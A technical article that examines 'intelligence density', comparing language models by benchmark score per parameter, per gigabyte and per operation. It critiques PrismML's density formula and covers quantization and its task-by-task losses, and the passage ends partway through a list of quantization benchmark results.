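# Comparing language models by capability per parameter, per gigabyte and per operation

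## How model size is counted, and the claim that it matters less

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. It makes each prediction by running the text so far through a long calculation that uses a fixed set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which they feed the model an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. A model's size usually means its parameter count, and for several years people also took that count as a rough measure of how good the model was. Researchers now often also report capability per parameter, per gigabyte of memory or per arithmetic operation, and these ratios are loosely called "intelligence density".

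Qwen3.8 27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba published on 14 August 2026, shows why capability per parameter interests people. It has 27 billion parameters. Three days after its release, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) that it had come within one point of two much larger Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (1.7 trillion). It had also tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI does not disclose Luna's size, so nobody outside the company can calculate its capability per parameter, and the same is true of most of the strongest models.

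The index comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests on other companies' models. It is a weighted average of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them. The current version uses nine benchmarks in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability.

Other records roughly match the August scores. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that sells access to the DeepSeek model, also gives it 53. *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists GLM-5.2 at 51 in June, and Willison's comparison puts it at 53 by mid-August. A change of grader may explain part of the rise. Early in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved several of its marking checks to a newer model; most scores shifted by less than a point, but one model gained 2.7. Given shifts of that size, a one-point gap is too small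 to rank the models, and it seems fairest to call the three level.

The firm has since made the index much harder. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test on which the best models had run out of room to improve, and doubled the weight of private test material to 40 percent to make the index harder for labs to game. After a further revision, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* shows the small model at 20, and Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813の知能、性能、料金の分析* shows the large one at 23. Neither model changed in between. The gap grew from one point in 53 to three points in 23. The harder tests may favour larger models, or the older ones may have overrated the smaller model, but the change could also mean very little.

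### Parameters, gigabytes and operations

A computer has to hold every parameter in memory, and how much memory that takes depends on how precisely it stores each one. Bits per weight is the average storage for a parameter. Developers commonly publish models at 16 bits per weight, and anyone can then squeeze the weights into fewer bits, a step called quantization, at some cost in accuracy. There are eight bits in a byte, so the size in gigabytes is the number of parameters in billions, times the bits per weight, divided by eight. For a model of 27 billion parameters:

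- at 16 bits, 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB
- at exactly 4 bits, 27 × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB

Actual model files are a little larger than the second figure, because most "4-bit" formats keep some of the numbers at higher precision. Precision can affect file size far more than the parameter count does. The start-up PrismML sells a model with 8.2 billion parameters stored at about one bit each. A table in PrismML's *Announcing 1-bit Bonsai* lists that model at 1.15 GB and Alibaba's older Qwen3 8B, which has almost the same number of parameters, at 16.38 GB.

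Parameters also require computation, but some models use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind Qwen3.8 27B, describes the model as dense, meaning that it uses every parameter to produce every token. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are mixture-of-experts models, in which most of the parameters sit in many parallel blocks and the model picks a few blocks for each token. GLM-5.2, a typical example, has 78 layers. The machine-learning researcher Raschka explains that all but the first three layers contain 256 such blocks each, of which the model selects 8 for a given token and adds one more that always runs. Mixture-of-experts models therefore have two parameter counts. Total parameters are all those the model stores, 753 billion for GLM-5.2. Active parameters are those it uses to produce one token, which Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2* puts at 40 billion, or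 about 5 percent of the total. This share is somewhat higher than the 3 percent of blocks selected (8 of 256) because other parts of the network run in full for every token.

The amount of computation depends on the number of active parameters. An operation (FLOP) is one addition or one multiplication, and a model needs roughly two per active parameter for each token, because it multiplies an incoming value by the parameter and then adds the product to a running total. A dense 27B model therefore performs about 54 billion operations per token. This matches the 54 GB above only by coincidence, since the memory figure comes from storing each parameter in two bytes. Storing the parameters at 4 bits instead would cut the memory by three quarters without changing the number of operations.

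The rule of two works best for short texts. In longer texts, relating each new token to all the earlier ones takes more operations, and designers can reduce these without changing the parameter count. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* notes that one change to how GLM-5.2 relates tokens cut the operations per token by a factor of 2.9 with a million tokens of text.

Even the advertised totals need checking. Z.ai advertises the GLM-5.2 family at 744 billion parameters, but the published file contains 753,329,940,480. DeepSeek's model is listed at 1.6 trillion in some places and 1.7 trillion in others. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro* attributes the difference to an extra module, attached to the August release, that speeds up text generation. NVIDIA (2026) gives 1.65 trillion. The discrepancy is larger for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba also published that August. It is advertised at 125 billion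 parameters, but SemiAnalysis found that this figure leaves out a lookup table of 51 billion, so the model stores 176 billion. Dividing a score by the advertised number would overstate the model's capability per parameter by about 40 percent.

### Why size became the yardstick

Parameter counts owe much of their standing to scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, the amount of text it was trained on and the computation used to train it. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models over a wide range of sizes and found that the error fell along a smooth curve, by about 5 percent for each doubling of the parameters when text and computation were plentiful. A lab could therefore estimate how well a larger model would perform before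 paying to train it. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised these laws in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), arguing that labs had been building models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which was trained on 300 billion tokens with roughly the same computation. Size was therefore never the only factor, even in the scaling laws. The curves also compare only models that one team made in one way. Developers changed both the training text and the training methods a great deal between 2022 and 2026, so a curve fitted to older models can't predict how a small new model will compare with a large old one.

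### What the claim amounts to

When PrismML, which grew out of research at the California Institute of Technology, launched its one-bit models in the spring of 2026, it predicted that the next big advances would come from "order-of-magnitude improvements in intelligence density, not just sheer parameter count". PrismML has its own formula for density, based on error rates and gigabytes. The company sells compressed models, so it has an interest in the prediction coming true. Qwen similarly describes the design of Flash-Next, in a passage quoted by SemiAnalysis, as "departing from the scaling-focused approach of simply increasing parameters and context windows".

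People who repeat this idea tend to run together three claims, and evidence for one of them may do little for the others:

1. Small models released now do as well as large models released earlier.
2. A model's size tells you little about what it can do.
3. Future progress will come more from raising capability per unit of size than from building larger models.

Taken at face value, the August scores suggest that small models have caught up with new large models as well as older ones, since DeepSeek released its model only a day before Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B. But a tie on an average can hide large differences. Artificial Analysis also publishes the separate test results, and Qwen3.8 27B does much better than GLM-5.2 on some tests and much worse on others. It completes more of a set of office-software workflows (48 percent against 28) and does slightly better on a test of command-line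 work (80 against 78). It scores only 5 percent on a test of research-level physics, where GLM-5.2 scores 21, and it answers fewer questions correctly on a test of factual recall (17 percent against 21). It also leads by 16 percent to 10 on a test of long professional documents, but some of that lead may have nothing to do with size, because Qwen3.8 27B can see images of the pages and GLM-5.2 receives only the extracted text.

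The best evidence that size is a poor guide comes from models that improved without growing. GLM-5.2 is the same size as its predecessor, GLM-5.1, and scored 11 points higher. Z.ai then built GLM-5.3 on the same base model and changed only the post-training, the later stage in which developers tune a finished base model on tasks and feedback. GLM-5.3 reached 60, so scores rose from 40 to 60 with no change in size. Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model went from 38 to 52 between versions 3.6 and 3.8, as a commenter noted in the forum thread started by anana_, *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*. The score can vary even for a single set of weights, because users can choose how much text Qwen3.8 27B writes to itself before answering. On the current index, it scores 10 with none and 20 at the highest setting.

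Models from one developer in one season share more of their training recipe, and among them size seems to help a little. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* gives Qwen3.8 Max 56 points, four more than the smaller 27B version. Max is Alibaba's line of most capable models, and according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the company had published weights only for smaller ones before this release. Factual recall seems harder to improve without adding parameters. When DeepSeek updated its smaller model, V4 Flash, at the end of July, the new version did far better on practical work tasks, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its accuracy on factual questions stayed at 37 percent, and connected this with its unchanged size of 284 billion parameters. Similarly, anana_ observed that Qwen3.8 27B recalls slightly less than version 3.6 did. So "size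 tells you little" may be nearly right for some abilities and wrong for others.

The prediction about future progress is the hardest to test because comparing current models can't settle it. A trend over time would help, and one research group reports that the best capability for a given size has doubled every few months, which it calls the Densing Law. But even a fast trend in density wouldn't show whether density replaces scale. If a better training method lifts a model of 27 billion parameters to the level of an older one with 753 billion, a developer can usually apply that method to the larger model too, as seems to have happened with GLM-5.3. Gains in density would then multiply the returns to scale. The prediction that density will drive progress requires the large model's advantage to shrink as methods improve.

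### The same comparison in different units

How impressive the opening case looks depends on what one counts. The table shows the three models as their developers released them. DeepSeek's file size is an estimate, based on around 1.55 trillion parameters in its expert blocks stored at 4 bits each and most of the remaining parameters stored at 8 bits each.

| Model | Score, August 2026 | Total parameters | Active parameters | Size as released | Operations per token |
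|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 52 | 27 billion | 27 billion | 54 GB | 54 billion |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 1,507 GB | 80 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | about 1.65 trillion | 49 billion | 850–900 GB | 98 billion |

Qwen3.8 27B matches GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many total parameters, and DeepSeek's model, which has about 60 times as many. Counted by active parameters, and so by operations per token, the two models are only 1.5 and 1.8 times its size, which makes the result moderately good rather than remarkable. The ratios are different again in gigabytes, and the order of the two larger models reverses. DeepSeek's model takes up a good deal less memory than GLM-5.2, despite having more than twice as many parameters, because DeepSeek released it at lower precision. If all three models are stored at 4 bits, the ratios return to 28 and 60, since gigabytes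 are proportional to total parameters when precision is equal.

The right unit of size depends on how the model is used. Someone running a model on a single machine at home has to fit all of it into memory, so its size in gigabytes matters most. A good graphics card can hold 13.5 GB but not 850 GB. A company serving the public shares one copy of the weights among hundreds of users, so memory per user is small and computation per token matters more. A model with fewer parameters can then cost more to use. Artificial Analysis paid an average of $3.53 per task to run its index on Qwen3.8 27B through Alibaba's service, and $1.77 on the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. Prices reflect more than computation, and they also depend on how many tokens a model uses for each answer, which is not in any of the columns above. Comparing models' capability for their size therefore requires a stated unit of size,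 a score that means the same thing for both models, and a rule for combining size and score.

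## Turning a test score into capability per gigabyte

PrismML combines size and score in a single formula:

density = −ln(1 − score/100) ÷ size in gigabytes

The score is a model's average percentage on a set of tests, so 1 − score/100 is its average error rate, and ln is the natural logarithm. For its 8-billion-parameter models the company averages six tests: exam questions, reasoning about short stories, school mathematics, programming, following instructions and operating software tools. One of these models is Ternary Bonsai 8B, a compressed version of Qwen3 8B in which each weight takes one of only three values. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai* gives it a score of 75.5 and a size of 1.75 GB. Qwen3 8B itself scores 79.3 and takes up 16.38 GB. The densities are:

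- Ternary Bonsai 8B: error 0.245, −ln(0.245) = 1.407, and 1.407 ÷ 1.75 = 0.80 per GB
- Qwen3 8B: error 0.207, −ln(0.207) = 1.575, and 1.575 ÷ 16.38 = 0.096 per GB

The compressed model is about eight times as dense as the original and scores four points lower. In a press release, PrismML (2026) describes density more loosely, as reasoning capability per unit of memory, compute and energy, but the formula leaves out compute and energy and uses only memory, in gigabytes.

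PrismML uses the logarithm because a point gained near the top of a test is usually harder to gain than a point in the middle. Going from 50 to 55 percent removes a tenth of a model's errors and adds 0.11 to the numerator. Going from 90 to 95 percent removes half of the errors and adds 0.69. This seems a sensible choice, and it makes the company's own products look slightly worse than a plain division would. Its first one-bit model, 1-bit Bonsai 8B, scores 70.5 at 1.15 GB. Dividing raw scores by size would make it 12.7 times as dense as Qwen3 8B, whereas PrismML claims 10.6 times. (The company got 10.6 by rounding Qwen's density up to 0.10. Without the rounding it is 11.0.)

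### Why the smallest file wins

Dividing by size affects the results far more than taking the logarithm does. 1-bit Bonsai 4B has half as many parameters as the 8B model and scores 62.7, almost eight points lower. PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 4B gguf*, a download page on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, lists the 1-bit 4B model's density as 1.744. The 8B model's density is only 1.062.

The same thing happens with larger models. In July 2026 PrismML released one-bit and three-valued versions of Qwen3.6 27B and compared them with other people's compressed builds of that model and of Google's Gemma 4 31B. The sizes, scores and published densities in the table below come from PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*. PrismML used the natural logarithm for its 8B models but switched to base 2 for these, so the last column recalculates the densities with the natural logarithm.

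| Build | Size (GB) | Average score | Density as published (base 2) | Density with natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit Bonsai 27B | 3.9 | 76.11 | 0.530 | 0.367 |
| Ternary Bonsai 27B | 5.9 | 80.49 | 0.400 | 0.277 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, "2-bit" | 9.4 | 72.73 | 0.199 | 0.138 |
| Gemma 4 31B, "2-bit" | 11.8 | 73.31 | 0.162 | 0.112 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, "4-bit" | 17.6 | 84.99 | 0.155 | 0.108 |
| Gemma 4 31B, "4-bit" | 23.3 | 83.41 | 0.111 | 0.077 |
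| Qwen3.6 27B, 16-bit | 54 | 85.07 | 0.051 | 0.035 |
| Gemma 4 31B, 16-bit | 61.5 | 84.58 | 0.044 | 0.030 |

Ranking the eight builds by density puts them in order of size, from smallest to largest. The sizes differ by a factor of 16, while the numerators (the logarithms of the error) differ by a factor of less than 1.5. The 2-bit build of Qwen3.6 27B therefore ranks above the 4-bit build, even though it scores 12 points lower and is both larger and worse than Ternary Bonsai 27B.

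To keep its density constant, a model that doubles in size has to double −ln(error), which means squaring its error rate. Qwen3 8B has an error rate of 20.7 percent, so a model twice its size would need 4.3 percent, and one ten times its size could make only about one error in seven million answers. Real models improve much more slowly. Qwen3 4B scores 77.1 on the same six tests at 8.04 GB, so going from 4B to 8B removed only about a tenth of the errors, and the density fell from 0.183 to 0.096.

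Scaling laws usually describe such gains with a power law, in which the error equals c × N^(−a) for a model of size N, with c and a as fitted constants. Substituting this into PrismML's formula gives

density = (a × ln N − ln c) ÷ N

The numerator grows with the logarithm of N and the denominator with N itself, so for large models density behaves like ln(N)/N, which shrinks towards zero. Density starts to fall once −ln(error) is greater than a. If a is roughly 0.14, as the two Qwen3 models suggest, density falls with size for any model that gets more than about 13 percent of the answers right. Two models are too few to estimate a reliably, but for density to still be rising at a score of 50 percent, every doubling in size would have to remove at least 38 percent of the errors, far more than it did for the Qwen3 models. Density calculated from plain percentages also eventually falls, since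 a score can't exceed 100 and the size can keep growing. Density should therefore be expected to fall as models grow, even when the larger model is well worth having.

### Baselines, logarithms and file sizes

PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* puts the one-bit model at 0.53 per GB, "more than 10x the full-precision baseline", which is the 16-bit model at 54 GB. Hardly anyone who wants to run a model on a laptop would use the 16-bit version, because the 4-bit build takes up 17.6 GB and loses only 0.08 points. 1-bit Bonsai 27B is 3.4 times as dense as the 4-bit build. PrismML also claims a lead of roughly 2.7 times over the best low-bit alternative, meaning the 2-bit build that scores 72.73, which is the best only in density.

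The comparisons for the 8B model have a similar weakness, because PrismML measured every competitor at 16 bits. If Qwen3 8B could be compressed as much as the 4-bit build of Qwen3.6 27B (about 5.2 bits per weight in practice) with as little loss in score, it would take up 5.3 GB and have a density of 0.30. Bonsai's lead would shrink from 11 times to 3.6 times. Smaller models may lose more when compressed, so Bonsai's true lead could be somewhat larger.

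PrismML's *Ternary-Bonsai-8B-gguf* calculates density with the natural logarithm, while the page for the 27B model uses base 2. In base 2, the logarithm is the number of times a model has halved its errors, starting from 100 percent, so a score of 50 gives one, 75 gives two and 87.5 gives three. Base 2 also makes every density 44 percent higher than the natural logarithm does, which distorts comparisons between the two pages but not within either one. The 27B model's published density of 0.53 is half the 8B model's 1.06, but with the natural logarithm it would be 0.37, about a third. The 27B announcement refers to density as the measure PrismML introduced with the 8B model and doesn't mention the switch. PrismML's home page, *Concentrating intelligence*, defines density as a negative logarithm without stating a base. PrismML also went from six tests to fifteen between the two releases, so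 the densities would not be strictly comparable even with the same logarithm.

The size in gigabytes can vary as well. PrismML's figure of 1.75 GB for Ternary Bonsai 8B is the size the model would have if software stored each three-valued weight as compactly as possible. Current software uses two bits for each weight, so the actual file is 2.18 GB and the density falls from 0.80 to 0.645. The version for Apple computers is 2.30 GB, according to PrismML's documentation, and has a density of 0.61. PrismML's *Bonsai 8B mlx 1bit* offers a 1.28 GB file but calculates the density from the 1.15 GB size of a different format. Using the 1.28 GB size would lower the density from 1.06 to 0.95.

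Ternary Bonsai 27B has a theoretical size of 5.9 GB and an actual size of 7.2 GB. The table uses its theoretical size but the actual sizes of the rival builds, which is a little unfair to them. With actual sizes throughout, Ternary Bonsai 27B is 2.1 times as dense as the 4-bit build instead of 2.6 times. These differences of 10 to 25 percent matter more than a small change in the score, since one extra point on the average raises the density of 1-bit Bonsai 8B by only about 3 percent.

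### Which score to use

Random guessing can produce a high density on multiple-choice tests. A program that picks at random among four options gets 25 percent, and −ln(0.75) is 0.288. If the program were a 0.24 GB file, its density would be 1.20, higher than that of 1-bit Bonsai 8B. Such a program could fit in a kilobyte, which would give it a density of nearly 290,000.

Guessing inflates PrismML's average less, because only two of its six tests are multiple choice, and random answers score almost nothing in programming or arithmetic. A guesser might still average about 10 percent across all six, which would give the 0.24 GB file a density of 0.44, more than four times that of Qwen3 8B.

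The usual remedy is to subtract the score that guessing would earn and rescale the rest, which for four options means (score − 25) ÷ 75. This lowers every model's −ln(error) by 0.288, so guessing yields zero. The reduction is proportionally larger for weaker models. On the exam questions, it would lower the numerator by 27 percent for 1-bit Bonsai 8B and by 16 percent for Qwen3 8B. PrismML doesn't apply the correction. In the title of a discussion on the page for PrismML's *Bonsai-27B-gguf*, at least one user, Green-Sky, has objected to the use of "raw" scores for intelligence density.

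A simple average also depends heavily on which tests it includes. Olmo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, averages 70.9 on the six tests, about level with 1-bit Bonsai 8B at 70.5. But Olmo scores only 38.4 on the test of operating software tools. Without that test, Olmo would average 77.4, close to Qwen3 8B at 79.0, while Bonsai would average 71.5. Whether the test belongs in the average depends on whether the user needs a model that can operate tools.

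PrismML's later releases show how much the choice of tests can change the assessment of a single model. In September, *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* reported that the new version scored 83.9 on a set of 20 tests, against 85.4 for Qwen3.8 27B, the model PrismML had compressed. The company called this 98.2 percent retention "practically 'lossless'". In November, *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* compared the same two models on seven tests, several of which consist of long tasks with many steps. The simple average was 53.6 for Bonsai 2 and 70.9 for Qwen3.8 27B, a retention of 76 percent.

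Bonsai 2 therefore has a density of 0.31 on the September tests and 0.13 on the November ones (in natural logarithms), and its density lead over the 16-bit original drops from 8.7 times to 5.7 times. The November tests probably exaggerate its weakness, since PrismML chose them to show how much a successor had improved. But Bonsai 2 scores 0 on a programming test where the original scores 30.1, so it is hard to call it practically lossless.

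Some of the tests in these averages are also saturated, meaning that good models already answer nearly every question correctly. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the 16-bit version of Qwen3.6 27B scores 99.4 and Ternary Bonsai 27B scores 99.2, a difference of one problem. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the compressed model scores slightly higher than the original (96.06 against 95.30). Tests like these raise both averages and make the two models look more alike.

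Taking the logarithm for each test separately would cause the opposite problem. On MATH-500, that one question would change −ln(error) by 0.288, as much as raising a score from zero to 25. PrismML avoids this by averaging the scores first. Reporting "retention" as a percentage of the original score also makes losses look small. 1-bit Bonsai 27B retains 90 percent of the original's score, but its error rate is 23.9 percent instead of 14.9, so it makes 60 percent more mistakes.

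Small differences need error bars, because each test is only a sample of possible questions. *Qwen3.8-27B-Escha-W2* is a rival 2-bit build of 10.15 GB. Its makers describe it as "not measurably worse" than their reference version, partly because it fell only one question behind on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions. For a model that scores around 85 percent, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so the test could easily miss a real loss of several points, and the result is weak evidence that the two builds are equal.

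A small test is more informative when two models' answers are compared item by item. Bartlett (2026), in *Bonsai 2 vs Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 3090*, gave both models the same 47 items. The 4-bit build of Qwen3.8 27B got 19 right and Bonsai 2 got 12. If each model had answered a different set of questions, the gap of 15 percentage points would have a standard error of about 10 and could be luck. But because the items were the same, if Bonsai 2 lost seven that Qwen got right and gained none that Qwen missed, a result this one-sided would happen by chance only about once in 64 tries. Bartlett also found that every lost item went wrong in the same field of the answer. This points to a specific weakness and is little evidence of how Bonsai 2 would do on other work.

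A composite index such as Artificial Analysis' depends less on any single test, but each revision of the index changes the densities calculated from it. Qwen3.8 27B would have a density of 0.0136 with its August score of 52 and 0.0041 with its current score of 20. The ratio of its density to DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813's changes much less, from about 16 to about 14, so ratios between models on the same version of an index are safer to use than the densities.

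The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, takes the difficulty of the tests into account. It uses a statistical model from educational testing, called item response theory, which assumes that

expected score on a test = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Epoch AI estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty and slope of every test together, from a large collection of published results. This allows it to compare two models that have never taken the same test, provided that other models link the tests they took. A good score on a difficult test also counts for more than the same score on an easy one.

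Dividing such a capability estimate by gigabytes would be a mistake, because the zero on the scale is arbitrary. Suppose a 10 GB model has a capability of 140 and a 20 GB model has 150. The smaller model gets 14 points per GB and the larger one 7.5. Subtracting 135 from both capabilities doesn't change how the models compare on any test, but the smaller model now gets 0.5 points per GB and the larger one 0.75, which reverses the ranking. The scale can still show which model is more capable, and by how many points.

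### Comparing models without dividing

There are three ways of comparing models that keep size and score apart, and each of them works with any of the scores above.

Someone who already has the hardware can look for the model with the best score that fits in memory, counting what the model needs while it runs as well as its file. On a graphics card with 24 GB, the best choice in the table for short texts is the 4-bit build of Qwen3.6 27B, which needs 19.2 GB with a text of 4,000 tokens. With 100,000 tokens it needs 25.6 GB and no longer fits, so the best choice becomes Ternary Bonsai 27B, which needs 14.7 GB. A 12 GB iPhone lets an app use only about 6 GB, so 1-bit Bonsai 27B is the only candidate. PrismML's density formula ranks the one-bit model first in all three cases, but choosing it on the graphics card would lower the score by four to nine points for no benefit.

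If the task sets a minimum standard, it makes more sense to look for the smallest model that reaches a fixed score. Ternary Bonsai 4B scores 70.7 with a 1.07 GB file and 1-bit Bonsai 8B scores 70.5 with 1.15 GB, so the 4B model gets about the same score with a file about 7 percent smaller. The comparison between Qwen3.8 27B and GLM-5.2 was also of this type, since their scores were nearly equal and their total parameter counts differed by a factor of 28. When the scores are equal, the numerators in PrismML's formula cancel and the densities differ only by the ratio of sizes, so the formula doesn't distort the comparison.

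The method is sensitive to the exact threshold. In the table, raising the requirement from 84.9 points to 85 changes the choice from the 17.6 GB build to the 54 GB one. The two builds are only 0.08 points apart, and one more correct answer in a 30-question mathematics contest would change the fifteen-test average by more than that. It is better to accept any model within a point or so of the target.

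For a survey of the whole field, with no particular budget or target, the most informative comparison is the Pareto frontier, the curve of models that no other model beats on both size and score. Only four of the eight builds in the table are on it: the two Bonsai models and the 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen3.6 27B. The 2-bit build of Qwen is not, although it came third by density. The frontier also shows how much the score rises with extra memory. Going from 1-bit to Ternary Bonsai adds 4.4 points for 2 GB, and going on to the 4-bit build of Qwen adds 4.5 points for another 11.7 GB. Going from 4 to 16 bits adds only 0.08 points for another 36.4 GB, and that gain may well be noise.

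A curve still depends on which models are included and the precision of their files. When PrismML launched Bonsai, its first one-bit models, it plotted 20 competitors between 1.2 and 16.4 GB and found that five of them formed the existing curve, which Bonsai then moved. The smallest and largest of those sizes are for 16-bit files. With 4-bit builds of the same models, much of the existing curve would probably have been at smaller sizes, and Bonsai's improvement would have looked smaller.

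In April, PrismML itself advised customers to choose models by memory budget, using the one-bit models when they need the smallest possible file and the three-valued ones when a little more memory is acceptable. Ternary Bonsai 8B scores five points higher than the one-bit version and is 0.6 GB larger. Many people would consider that a good trade, although its density is a quarter lower.

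## What lower precision saves in memory and costs in ability

PrismML's builds have as many parameters as the models they come from, so their small files are entirely the result of quantization. Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a short list, because a choice from a short list takes few bits to record. Software does this for a group of weights at a time. It stores one scale factor for the whole group at 16 bits, and for each weight it stores only a small whole number, which it multiplies by the scale factor when the model runs. Four weights from such a group might come out like this:

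| Original weight | 4 bits (scale 0.044) | Three values (scale 0.29) | One bit (scale 0.19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| −0.12 | −0.13 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.19 |
| −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.29 | −0.19 |

Four bits allow sixteen whole numbers, from −8 to 7, and every weight stays close to its original value. Three-valued (ternary) storage allows only −1, 0 and 1, which turns the two small weights into zero. One bit records only the sign, so 0.05 ends up as large as 0.31. Models can tolerate such errors because each step of the calculation adds up thousands of products, and the errors partly cancel. At one or two bits this cancellation is usually not enough, and methods that work at such low precision must also make the weights compensate for one another's errors.

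PrismML stores one 16-bit scale factor for every 128 weights, which adds 16/128 = 0.125 bits to each weight. A one-bit weight therefore takes 1.125 bits, including one for its sign. The 27B model has about 27.3 billion language weights, which take up 3.8 GB at this size, close to the advertised 3.9 GB. A ternary weight has three possible values, which carry log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of information, so it needs 1.585 + 0.125 = 1.71 bits. Smaller groups would match the original weights more closely, but a scale factor for every 32 weights would add half a bit to each weight.

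File formats rarely reach these minimums. Apple's format stores two 16-bit numbers per group, which raises the one-bit model to 1.25 bits per weight. The first ternary 27B model stored each value in a two-bit slot and needed 2.125 bits per weight. In September, PrismML closed most of the gap to the minimum by packing the values more tightly, which reduced the file to 5.93 GB, or 1.76 bits per weight, according to a post on the Korean forum PyTorchKR (2026). Five ternary values fit in one byte because they have only 243 combinations and a byte can represent 256.

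The labels on other builds are less exact. PrismML calculates that the "2-bit" build of Qwen3.6 27B averages 2.8 bits per weight and the "4-bit" build of Gemma 4 31B averages 6.0.

### When the rounding happens

Most compressed models that people download were converted from finished 16-bit models. Someone other than the developer can usually do this in hours, without any training. PrismML also starts from a finished model, but its method is more elaborate than plain rounding.

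A developer can also round the weights during training. In quantization-aware training, the model computes its predictions with rounded weights, while the training software keeps a precise copy and applies its corrections to that copy. Over many corrections, this produces weights that still work after rounding. Google released Gemma 4 checkpoints made this way in June 2026. In PrismML's tests, Google's build of the 31-billion-parameter model lost 1.2 points. The plain 4-bit conversion of Qwen3.6 27B lost almost nothing, but the two models may differ in how well they tolerate rounding. PrismML lists no plain 4-bit Gemma, so we can't tell from its results whether the extra training helped.

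BitNet, a family of models from Microsoft researchers, uses very low precision from the start of training. This avoids rounding the weights of a finished model, but the developer has to pay for a complete training run instead of starting from an existing model such as Qwen. BitNet models also have no 16-bit original to be measured against, so they have to be compared with other models of the same file size.

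### What Bonsai 27B loses, task by task

Results for Bonsai 27B differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table below gives the scores PrismML published for its July models. The last column shows how many more mistakes the one-bit version makes than the 16-bit original.

| Task | Qwen3.6 27B, 16-bit | Ternary Bonsai | 1-bit Bonsai | Extra mistakes, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
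| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 | 77% |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 60% |
| Tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 70% |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 | 58% |
| Knowledge and science | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 | 57% |
| Images | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 47% |
| All 15 tests | 85.1 | 80.5 | 76.1 | 60% |

PrismML described mathematics and coding as "nearly untouched", which is roughly fair for the ternary model if the loss is measured in points. For the one-bit model, mathematics had the largest proportional increase in mistakes, because the original model made so few. The company also wrote that tool calling "stays within a few points of full precision", which is hard to reconcile with its own table, where the ternary model lost 6 points and the one-bit model lost 14.

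The ternary model lost different amounts on the two tests behind the tool-use score. It lost 2.7 points on BFCL, which mostly checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments, and 9.3 on τ²-Bench, where the model has to handle a customer's request over a whole conversation. The larger loss may come from accumulated errors, because a model needs many correct steps in a row to finish such a task. If it gets 99.9 percent of steps right, and any wrong step makes the task fail, it completes about 90 percent of 100-step tasks. At 99 percent it completes 37 percent. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the effect is usually weaker, but losing less than one point of accuracy per step can still greatly reduce the share of tasks completed.

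Bonsai 2 27B, the September version, looked much better. Its reported retention was 98.2 percent, with small losses in nearly every area, including 2.2 points in tool use, 0.6 in coding and 2.7 in knowledge. It beat the original by 1.4 points at following instructions. *Bonsai 2 27B* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on the same tests an ordinary 4-bit build of 17.6 GB retained 98.7 percent and a 2-bit build of 9.4 GB retained 84.1 percent. It also cites an objection from an online discussion of the launch that the tests left out long runs with many agent steps, where rounding errors would probably add up.

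PrismML's November results confirmed the objection. Bonsai 2 kept only 76 percent of the original model's average score. On AppWorld, where a model operates a set of simulated apps, it scored 51.2, compared with 93.2 for the original. It lost about 20 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and 18 on a set of command-line tasks, but only about 4 on two tests that ask for a single piece of code.

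Its successor, Bonsai 2.5, takes up the same 5.9 GB and recovers most of the loss. It scores 90.5 on AppWorld and 75.6 on SWE-bench Verified, where the original scores 80.6. Across all seven tests it averages 67.2, against the original's 70.9. Since the size is the same, 1.76 bits per weight can't have been what limited Bonsai 2. PrismML attributes part of the improvement to fixing excessive thinking and repetitive loops. People outside the company have had only a few days to check these results.

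### Where quality starts to fall

In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Piotr Migdał tested the model at several precisions, spending about $3,000 on rented hardware. He used builds from Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of popular models, and first confirmed that the 16-bit model reproduced Qwen's published scores.

- The 8-bit build (29 GB) was about as good as the original on science questions and on following instructions. He did not run it on command-line tasks.
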